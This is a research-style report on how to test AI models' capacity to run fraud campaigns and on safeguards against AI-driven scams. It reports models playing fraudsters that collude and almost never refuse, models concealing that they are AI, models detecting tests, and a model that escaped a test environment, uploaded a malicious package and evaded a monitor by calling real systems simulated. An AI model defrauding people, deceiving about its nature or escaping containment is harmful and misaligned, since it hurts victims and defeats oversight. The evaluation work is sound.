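There is also a practical case for investigating misuse instead of testing persuasion, because a laboratory score is little help in estimating how many people a scammer can reach, which OpenAI considers a significant part of a scam's success. But investigations begin only after scammers have started using the model. Tests before release could at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, in time to add safeguards.

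European rules limit how far a company can set manipulation aside. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a template safety framework that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The template includes harmful manipulation as one of its four main risk categories. OpenAI signed the EU code a few months after its April decision, and Anthropic and Google have also signed it. xAI, which makes Grok, also treats manipulation as a capability to assess before release, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) places it beside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

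### Tests of willingness

Anthropic (2026) tested models from six developers, including its own, in simulations designed to bring out bad behaviour, so the results are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in normal use. It distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own aims. Writing a romance scam for a user is an example of harmful compliance.

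Another test, specific to persuasion, measures whether a model tries to persuade a simulated partner, regardless of whether it succeeds. In August 2025, four leading models nearly always tried when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory, and tried less often when it was clearly harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in a later round GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse.

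In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that several frontier models would argue for conspiracy theories to human participants, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Willingness can evidently rise or fall from one release to the next, so these results go out of date quickly. Published work has also shown that determined users can get round refusals, so a fraudster could still misuse a capable model that scores low on willingness.

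### MakeMePay

Before it dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, OpenAI tested models with a game called MakeMePay. One model plays a con artist and tries to talk another, the "mark", into handing over some of an imaginary $100. OpenAI recorded how often the con artist received a payment and what share of the money it collected.

Ranking models by how often they get paid can give a different order from ranking them by how much they collect. In early 2025, GPT-4.5 got paid more often than OpenAI's earlier models, partly because it asked for only two or three dollars, but its payments tended to be smaller. Suppose one model gets $3 each from 60 of 100 targets, while another gets $50 each from 20. The first succeeds three times as often but collects $180, compared with $1,000 for the second. The first would be better suited to charging thousands of people a fake delivery fee, and the second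 to defrauding someone of their savings.

In OpenAI's tests, the target of the con was GPT-4o, which lost nothing by giving away imaginary money. Each game lasted only one conversation, so the model playing the con artist never had to keep a story consistent across several contacts.

OpenAI had an even narrower test, ChangeMyView, named after an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. A model replied to a post, and human raters compared its persuasiveness with that of replies from forum members. The test measured the quality of one written argument, with no deception or pressure.

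### Ten fraudsters and a hundred targets

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network in which AI models played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters started with posts drawn from 28 kinds of fraud, such as fake investments, prizes and charities. They were told to make as much money as possible, and they chose their own methods. They could post, comment, send private messages and confer with one another in secret.

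The researchers calculated the share of private conversations that ended in fraud and the share of all ordinary users who lost money.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversations that ended in fraud | Ordinary users defrauded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
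| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

Small differences in the last column mean little. Llama 3.1 405B defrauded 4% of users even though none of its private conversations succeeded, which the paper does not explain. The paper also reports DeepSeek-V3's result as 11% in one place and 18% in another, for what appears to be the same contest of 10 fraudsters against 100 users.

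DeepSeek-R1's lead is too large to dismiss in this way, and it came mostly from reaching more users. Its agents kept their posts in view by writing 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's agents. They privately contacted 75% of the ordinary users and defrauded 41%, equivalent to 55% of those contacted. DeepSeek-V3's agents contacted only 16%, so even its lowest result, 11% of users defrauded, is equivalent to 69% of those contacted. As with the scam networks' adverts, the number of victims depended heavily on how many people the fraudsters reached.

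Cooperation also made the agents much more effective. When Ren and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's agents from conferring, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the success rate in private conversations fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring corroboration, because agents could back up one another's posts and approach the same target. But conferring also let them share tactics and information about targets, so we cannot attribute the drop to corroboration alone.

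Fraud succeeded more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1 had defrauded its target in 10.8% of conversations after 5 rounds and in 60.2% after 40. The researchers suggest that long conversations may wear down a target's ability to recognise fraud, but a constant chance of success in every round would produce almost the same figure. If 10.8% of the remaining targets give in during each block of five rounds, then 1 − 0.892⁸, or about 60%, will have given in after eight blocks. Claude Sonnet 4 began at almost the same rate but reached 76.5%, more than a constant chance would predict, so a decline in targets' ability to recognise fraud may explain part of its result.

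The model playing the users mattered as much as the model playing the fraudsters. DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users when a mid-sized model, Qwen-2.5-32B, played them, 4% when a larger Qwen model did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 itself did. The fraud rate was also higher when there were more fraudsters per user. Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12%) but only 7 of 500 (1.4%).

Almost none of the models refused, even though their instructions openly described a fraud. Only Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the others, refused 0.3% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may refuse more, but they are also more capable, and in this simulation more capable models generally defrauded more users.

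Ren and colleagues also tested several defences. Warning labels reduced DeepSeek-V3's share of victims from 15% to 10%, but its success rate in private conversations rose from 45.8% to 50.0%. The researchers infer that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings. However, the percentages imply only about 24 private conversations per run, so the rise could be one extra success.

Two other defences had effects too large for variation between runs to explain. A monitoring model that removed suspicious accounts cut the share of victims from 15% to 3%. It caught about three-quarters of DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters and removed no ordinary users. Instructing all the ordinary users to warn one another cut the share to 2%, and instructing only half of them worked nearly as well. Real users embarrassed about losing money may be slower to post a warning than models instructed to post one.

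### Pursuing a goal through conversation

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the way researchers set up a model can change how capable it appears. The study compared ordinary chat with a setup borrowed from AI agents. In ordinary chat, a model that reasons privately before replying usually loses that reasoning by its next turn. In the agent setup, the model makes each remark by calling a software tool and receives the other side's answer as the tool's result, so it keeps its earlier reasoning throughout the conversation.

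Two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, took part in 15,678 simulated conversations, with models also playing the people on the other side. Their tasks were to achieve social goals, comfort someone in distress, raise money for Save the Children and bargain over second-hand goods. None was to defraud anyone.

| Outcome | Model | Ordinary chat with private reasoning | Agent arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
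| Average donation, out of $2 | Qwen | $0.68 | $0.76 |
| Average donation, out of $2 | DeepSeek | $0.67 | $0.69 |
| Buyer got the target price or better | Qwen | 13.2% | 28.8% |
| Buyer got the target price or better | DeepSeek | 7.2% | 16.0% |

The most striking results were in bargaining, where both models more than doubled their success rate with no extra training. DeepSeek's two-cent gain in donations is no larger than the normal variation between repeats. Retained reasoning does not fully explain the gains, because Qwen still did worse on all four tasks in an ordinary chat that kept its reasoning than in the agent arrangement. The agent arrangement also reduced reasoning per turn by 42% to 82%, which would make long conversations cheaper to run.

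In transcripts of 18 emotional-support conversations, the models drew out new information with a well-aimed question 13 times under the agent arrangement and twice in ordinary chat with reasoning. The researchers chose these scenarios because the agent arrangement had done well in them, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere. Still, o3's main weakness in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game was failing to ask questions, so a different arrangement might have made it more persuasive there.

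A safety test that uses ordinary chat could underestimate what a fraudster would get from the same model. Google's framework accounts for this by calling for tests with the kinds of additional software people are likely to build around a model.

### How much of a fraud each test covers

| Test | Scope | Target | Capability or propensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView | One message | People, as raters | Capability |
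| MakeMePay | One conversation | A model | Capability |
| Google's studies, described by King | One conversation | People | Both, scored separately |
| FAR.AI's persuasion test | One conversation | A model | Propensity |
| Costello and colleagues | One conversation | People | Mainly capability, with refusals noted |
| Ren and colleagues | A campaign on one platform | Models | Mainly capability, with refusals counted |
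| Chen and colleagues (goal pursuit) | One conversation | Models | Capability |

Only the simulated social network follows a fraud from first contact to payment, and its fraudsters could not send emails, make phone calls or build websites. Even on one platform they made mistakes, most commonly repeating steps, not noticing when to stop and drifting away from the task. These mistakes would do more harm to a campaign that had to keep its story consistent across several channels. DeepSeek-R1, which defrauded the most users, made them less often than the other four models compared.

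## How to test whether a model could run a whole campaign

A test of a whole campaign would give a model a goal, several channels and a pool of targets, and measure how far it gets without help. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately. The harder problems are finding suitable targets and keeping the test away from the public.

### Counting human help

A model runs a campaign "on its own" if nobody steps in between the first contact and the final request. Evaluators can measure this by counting interventions, meaning anything a person does after the start that changes what the system does next. Rewriting a message, picking the next target or reminding the model what it said yesterday counts as an intervention, but watching does not. If a safety monitor ends a run, evaluators should record the run as stopped instead of counting an intervention, since the monitor did not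 help the model.

The kind of help matters too. Someone who restarts a crashed program needs no skill at fraud, but someone who chooses a target does part of the model's job. The count also leaves out help given before the start. If a specialist writes a detailed plan and the model follows it, the count is zero, even though the specialist planned the campaign. Evaluators should therefore report who prepared what and how long it took.

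A count of zero human interventions is realistic even for long tasks. Anthropic's September 2026 account of its cybersecurity tests describes runs in which models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input. But those models were attacking computers and did not have to keep up a deception for days.

Measuring uplift requires a different experiment, in which researchers give a random half of the participants access to the model and compare what the two halves achieve per hour.

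### Five abilities and the whole campaign

Evaluators can divide a campaign into abilities and score each one against a suitable comparison.

| Ability | What to measure | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing whom to approach | Share of the chosen targets who comply | The share when a program picks targets at random |
| Keeping one story consistent across channels | Contradictions that a target could notice | Contradictions by a human team with the same brief |
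| Remembering | Details from the target that the model still gets right days later | Its accuracy a few minutes after hearing them |
| Responding to doubt | Share of targets who carry on after raising a doubt | The share when the reply ignores the doubt |
| Deciding when to stop | Messages to people who have clearly refused or already complied | The fewest messages that would have achieved the same result |

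Consistency and memory need separate scores because a system can remember everything a target said and still contradict itself about the case number.

Suppose evaluators set a pass mark for each of five stages, and a system passes each stage in 80% of the runs that reach it. The share of runs that pass all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the pass rate at each stage rose to 90%, that share would rise to about 59%.

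| Pass rate at each stage | Pass rate for all five stages |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

A new model that seems only modestly better at each ability could therefore be more than twice as likely to finish.

The multiplication works only if each rate comes from runs that passed the earlier stages. If evaluators test the five abilities separately and the model scores 80% on each, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if the same runs failed every test, and 0% if a different fifth of the runs failed each one. Evaluators can study the later stages with less effort by starting some runs midway, from a prepared history. But a prepared history doesn't contain the model's own earlier mistakes, so they also need complete runs.

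If the stages are independent and a person can always repair a failed one, 33% of runs finish without help, 74% with at most one intervention, and 94% with at most two. Reporting only the 33% would greatly understate how useful the system is to a criminal who can spare someone to supervise it.

### Victims, losses and cost

Suppose an AI system approaches 10,000 people and succeeds with 0.3% of them, while a human team approaches 500 and succeeds with 3%. The humans' success rate is ten times as high, but the AI has 30 victims to their 15.

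The AI can approach so many more people because each contact costs less. If contacting each target costs $1 with the AI and $20 with the human team, a $10,000 campaign costs $333 per victim with the AI and $667 with the team. A fraud that takes $500 from each victim would then make money for the AI's operator and lose money for the human team. These costs are invented, but they show how cheaper contact can make smaller frauds profitable.

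As in MakeMePay, the amount taken also matters. If the human team takes $20,000 from each victim and the AI takes $2,000, the team causes $300,000 in losses and the AI causes $60,000. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of targets reached, the share who comply, the average loss and the cost.

*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests how well AI agents resist simulated fraudsters, and reports losses as well as attack success rates. Attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 11.7% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Claude's average loss per task was nearly four times as high.

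Scale is the hardest of these to estimate. The figure of 10,000 targets in the example holds only if the AI can get its messages delivered, but real phone companies and platforms block suspicious accounts. A realistic test would limit the number of contacts and sometimes close the model's accounts. Without such limits, evaluators could project a large number of successes from a tiny success rate by assuming enough targets.

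Small tests can also miss a low success rate. If the true rate is 0.3%, a test on 500 people has a 22% chance of finding no victims. Finding none would still be compatible with a rate of about 0.6%, or 60 victims among 10,000 people.

### Comparison groups and sample size

A test with human participants needs at least four groups:

- The AI contacts one group through several channels.
- It contacts a second group equally often, with the same story and request, through a single channel.
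- A human team contacts a third group through several channels, with the same information and time as the AI.
- The fourth group receives the request from a stranger with no supporting story.

The last group is easy to overlook, but the success rates are hard to interpret without it. If 12% of people would install a free app for any polite stranger, a 15% success rate would be little evidence of the model's skill at deception. Comparing the first two groups shows whether extra channels help the AI, but separating the effect of corroboration from that of simply changing channels would take the fuller phishing trial described earlier. Professional security testers would be a better human baseline than university staff with six hours' training, because they already do this work legally.

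The number of people required depends on the smallest difference that matters. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 10% to 15%:

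n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

Four groups would therefore need about 2,700 people. The week-long romance-baiting experiment had 22.

The human team's group may need to be larger still. If 20 testers each contact 34 people, each tester's results will be somewhat alike because testers differ in skill. Even a slight correlation (0.02) among those results would raise the number of people needed from 680 to about 1,130.

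Mass fraud is much harder to study in this way. Detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% would take about 7,800 people per group.

### When simulated targets predict people

Models can cheaply simulate thousands of victims, but their answers are useful only if the models respond to persuasion as people do. Several studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary models often do not.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people report how strongly they believed a claim after each message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their belief. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then partly returned to their original view.

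The researchers then tested a deliberately bad persuader on simulated targets. It only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. When an ordinary model played the target, its stated position shifted more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. Among six persuaders ranked by their effect on this target, the repetitive persuader came second, ahead of four leading models.

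They also built a target that keeps explicit probabilities for the claim and a few related beliefs. Software splits each message into separate arguments and adjusts the probabilities, and a model then puts the target's reply into words. Repetition ranked last against this target.

That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the new target predicts individuals. A model that judged the transcripts gave the new target 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary model. But when the researchers started each simulated target from a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcomes with those of similar people, the new target's average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary model. The new target also represents only beliefs about debating topics, such as whether social media makes people stupid, and not trust in a particular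 person. The study did not ask anyone to hand over money.

Ordinary models are also poor judges of which arguments persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum behind OpenAI's ChangeMyView test. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If this carries over to fraud, tests with simulated targets could understate how persuasive a romance scam is and overstate how persuasive a fake bank official is.

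Other errors make an AI system look more successful than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely pushed back on mistakes, so the AI system being tested succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers.

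Evaluators cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard amount. In a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers overstated success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. In the persuasion game by Moore and colleagues, when o3 had to ask what its target wanted, it rarely persuaded a strictly rational program but persuaded about half of the people playing the same role.

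Reading the transcripts for manipulative language does not solve the problem either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after conversations with an AI, which in some cases had a hidden motive. Existing methods for detecting manipulation did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. Models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but they still left at least three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

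Simulated targets are still good enough for testing consistency and memory, because evaluators can find contradictions between an email and a phone call in the transcripts, whoever received them. The model's responses to doubt, its choice of targets and the final compliance rate all depend on how people react, so evaluators should first try several persuaders on both people and simulated targets. If both tests rank the persuaders in the same order, with differences of similar size, the simulation can help screen new models. If a new model ranks unusually high or low, evaluators should then test it on people, because its rank may come from a weakness that only the simulation has.

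Evaluators can also vary the simulated targets. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models fairly accurately follow a specified rule for updating beliefs. Evaluators could therefore include some targets who react strongly to each new cue and others who hardly react, and measure how much the result depends on the mix.

Some people now let AI agents handle their messages and payments, and fraudsters can target those agents directly. In tests of these attacks, the model is the actual victim rather than a stand-in for a person. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested 11 models in this role, using more than 30 simulated apps and 320 tasks that they designed with anti-fraud specialists. On the Chinese-language tasks, the attacks succeeded between 16.9% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the model. Every model verified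 requests on its own initiative in less than a third of cases.

### What researchers can ask of volunteers

Researchers still need real people for the parts of the test that simulations cannot predict. They can't risk participants' savings, but they can ask them to do harmless things, such as install a safe app or enter a made-up password on a test page. They can also give each participant $20 at the start, which the participant keeps unless the persuader talks them out of it, and return any lost money at the end. This gives people something to lose, though they may be less careful with a gift than with their own wages.

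The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues is the closest precedent. The ethics board let the researchers conceal that one partner was an AI because the risk was no greater than in ordinary online messaging and the experiment would not have worked without the deception. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links and media from the chats. Software scanned for worrying keywords, staff read the conversations twice a day, and the researchers had rules for stopping and for referring people to help. At the end, they explained the deception and offered to delete each person's data. They recorded no harm.

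Debriefing is especially important after a long deception, because a participant may have grown fond of someone who does not exist. Researchers can also use it to ask when the participant first became suspicious, while the memory is fresh.

Consent makes a test less realistic and could bias the results in either direction. People who know that an experiment is under way may look for tricks, or they may be too trusting because they assume that a university would not let them come to harm. Those who know exactly what the test involves can only say what they would do. Francia and colleagues accepted that limit in their phishing study to avoid deceiving anyone through a real inbox.

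A partial remedy is to ask people to agree to be tested at an unspecified time in the next six months. Many will have stopped expecting the test by the time the first message arrives. The results would still not cover people the researchers screened out because of distress, and some of them may be among the easiest to defraud.

Personal information raises a separate problem. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that trains a model on its employees' emails, sends them personalised phishing messages and records how many log in to a copy of its website. The university keeps the results anonymous, but that doesn't make up for feeding private correspondence to a model. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to write a short profile for the test, and give that profile to both the AI and the human team.

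### Models that notice the test

Models, like participants, may detect that a test is under way. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Newer models from each of the three big American developers did better than older ones.

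A model that recognises a test might behave well because someone is watching, behave badly because it assumes nobody can get hurt, or hide what it can do. The evidence on how often this matters is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on its answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

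Evaluators can check whether a model performs differently when it suspects a test by running the same campaign with more and fewer signs of testing. If the model does much worse when the signs are obvious, its low score is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed the test is less informative, because it may realize it was a test only when asked.

Willingness is harder to measure in a simulation than ability. When Anthropic recreated one of its cybersecurity incidents in a simulated environment, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. In all of those runs, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. This was correct, so the rates may overstate how often the models would harm real people. But a model that too readily assumes its victims are fake could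 also harm real ones.

### Keeping the test closed

In four incidents that Anthropic studied, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how two of these tests went wrong. In one, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In the other, Mythos 5 signed up for a free email address, used it to open an account on a public software registry, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems ran.

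Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and too ready to explain away signs that the systems were real. Its pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was.

A fraud test carries a similar risk, because a model told to reach people may look for more accounts and targets. One stray message could frighten someone who never agreed to take part. Evaluators should therefore start with a closed simulation that has its own email, phone system and websites. SEA's simulated apps suggest that this is feasible, although He and colleagues built them to test the targets. To test the fraudster, evaluators would keep the targets the same and change the model that contacts them.

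Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that run its cybersecurity tests, and most of them suit a fraud test too:

- Block internet access by default, and check the block before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the task is possible, since a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open by mistake, while "you have no internet access" becomes false.
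- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the limits.

Evaluators should also check that invented names, phone numbers and web addresses do not belong to anyone.

Tests with volunteers cannot be completely closed, because the messages have to reach real people. But the model doesn't need their phone numbers or email addresses. It can send each message to a code name, and a separate relay can deliver it only if the code name belongs to a volunteer who has not withdrawn.

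The monitor should judge the model's actions without relying on its explanations. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

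## Safeguards at AI companies

Before release, a closed test can measure what a model can do. After release, the company has to keep customers from using the model for fraud, which it can try to do at several points.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness against fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The company trains the model to turn down harmful requests | The request may look harmless |
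| Message filter | Separate software checks each message | It misses harm that builds up over many messages |
| Monitoring | Software judges whole conversations, or everything one customer does | It raises false alarms and reads private material |
| AI disclosure | The model admits to being an AI when someone asks | It does nothing when a person passes on the model's words |
| Customer checks | The company finds out who a business customer is and what it sells | A real business can still deceive people |
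| Voice-cloning limits | The company asks for proof that the voice's owner agreed | A fake bank employee can use any voice |
| Bans | Investigators close a network's accounts | The fraud has usually begun by then |

### Messages that look harmless

Refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose. Scammers often ask only for translations and friendly replies, and a model that refused those would fail many people writing to a partner in another language. Users who are refused, whether they want help with fraud or political manipulation, can also carry on without the model. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead.

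Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to software developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations because, for ethical reasons, they did not send real ones to outside companies. Each conversation covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before anyone took the target's money. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations. GPT-4.1 also wrote other scams and ordinary chats for comparison.

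| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of dialogues in which the filter flagged at least one message. When the researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages, they judged every flag to be a mistake, so the true detection rate was zero. One filter, for example, had classified gentle teasing as harassment. Even the 18.8% figure is probably due to the length of the dialogues. A week-long dialogue has at least 210 messages, and a filter that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 would flag about 19% of dialogues that long.

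OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to find abusive language, so it is unsurprising that they caught none of the other scams. Llama Guard's results are more informative, because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats, and none of the romance-baiting. A romance-baiting scammer might ask how someone's day went, mention their daughter by name or bring up a good investment, and each of these messages is harmless on its own. The harm comes from the messages' purpose and where they lead, which a filter cannot judge from one message. A stricter filter would mostly flag more messages between friends and couples.

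The test was difficult for the filters because the dialogues were synthetic and did not include the theft. But AI companies often do not see the theft either, because scam compounds tend to have people carry out the final stage.

### Whether models admit to being AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models would disclose that they were AI. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions they had used for their AI chat partner, including one to keep up a human persona. They asked each model 100 times, in five different ways, whether it was an AI, and none of the models ever disclosed that it was.

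Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested a wider range of models for *RealityTest* (2026), using questions collected from 784 people in 49 countries. The models played roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about whether to disclose that they were AI. When asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed it at rates ranging from 8% to 92%, and the six speech models at rates from 10% to 57%. GPT-4o disclosed it 13% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time.

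Those rates describe models whose operators (the businesses that build services on them) have not tried to hide anything. When the researchers told the best-performing models to conceal that they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. These lower rates are the relevant ones for fraud, because a fraudster will give that instruction. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, found that all eight flagship models in another test obeyed such instructions, and that seven claimed to be human even without them when the task rewarded it.

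Giving a model a role can also be enough to stop it from disclosing that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed that they were AI in over 99% of responses under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when they played professionals. The models were asked about their knowledge and expertise, but not asked outright what they were.

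A company could instead train its model to disclose that it is an AI and prevent operators from switching this behaviour off. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) takes this approach and sets out how a model should respond to different kinds of question, including direct ones like "Are you human?" A game character or AI companion could stay in role until a user sincerely wanted to know whether it was an AI. The EU's AI Act and a California law already require some disclosure, but criminals will ignore them, so the effect on fraud depends on whether the model discloses even when its operator doesn't want it to.

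Even if AI models reliably disclosed that they are AI when asked, many targets would not learn that an AI was involved. Only 31% of the responses collected for *RealityTest* asked directly whether the other party was an AI, and people were less direct in dating scenarios, perhaps because the question could offend a real match. A scam worker who copies replies from ChatGPT can also leave out any admission that an AI wrote them. Disclosure is therefore most useful against fraud in which the AI talks to the target unsupervised.

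### Judging the whole conversation

If the harm lies in a pattern across messages, a detector that checks each message separately can miss it. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of a conversation and reassesses the conversation every five messages, or every two once the danger seems high. It caught 126 of 128 scam conversations (98.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless ones (2.7%). The part that checks single messages caught only 25% of the scams by itself.

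The difference was larger for 83 romance frauds with a median length of 469 messages. Checking single messages caught 7% of them, and judging only the last six messages caught 48%. The full system caught all of them, after nine messages on average. But this collection contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

Adnan and colleagues therefore wrote 76 harmless conversations that open the way scams often do, such as with a wrong-number text or a relative who needs money. The system flagged five of them (6.6%), and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%. The conversations covered eight categories, but none was a genuine romance, so the rate is unknown for the harmless conversations that most resemble romance-baiting, including those on dating and companionship apps.

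Stopping a scam in time also requires recognizing when the scammer is about to make the final request. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this, using 11,573 scam conversations reconstructed from victims' reports. Four general-purpose models did worse than a simple rule based only on how far the conversation had gone. Models trained on such conversations mostly did better than the rule. With false alarms fixed at 10%, warnings came on average between 1.3 and 2 turns before the request.

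That 10% is not comparable to Adnan and colleagues' 2.7%, because every conversation in *PreScam* was a scam. A false alarm there was a warning that came too early, and a victim might well have welcomed it.

Work on other kinds of misuse has found a similar problem with timing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) covers cases where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. The best monitors were good at telling these transcripts from harmless ones, but all were poor at locating where the harm began. Their accuracy is good enough to close an account afterwards, but not to stop a fraud before the victim pays.

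### One right alert in 110

Because nearly all conversations with an AI model are honest, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is fraudulent and that the detector catches 90% of frauds. Among a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, about one in 110, would be correct.

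The result depends heavily on how common fraud is among the conversations the detector examines:

| Share of conversations that are fraudulent | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

The first row may even be optimistic, because false-alarm rates can rise outside the laboratory. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity for signs of hacking. Monitors set to a 1% false-alarm rate on one dataset flagged 2.0% to 2.4% of harmless sessions in other data. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the fraud detector in the example would be right about once in 220 alerts.

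Human reviewers could sort the true alerts from the false ones, but at five minutes each, 10,089 alerts would take about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for each fraud found. Reviewers also make mistakes. When Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 people, the participants recognised 73.5% of the scams but called only 49.5% of the harmless conversations safe, with "not sure" counted as wrong. Trained staff should do better, but they may also start to dismiss real frauds if they see a hundred false alarms for each one.

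A second automatic check could cut the workload. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, 181 alerts would remain, and 45% of them would be correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second model that reads the same affectionate messages will probably misjudge the same couples, so the second check should use other evidence, such as whether the customer is sending the same life story to thirty people.

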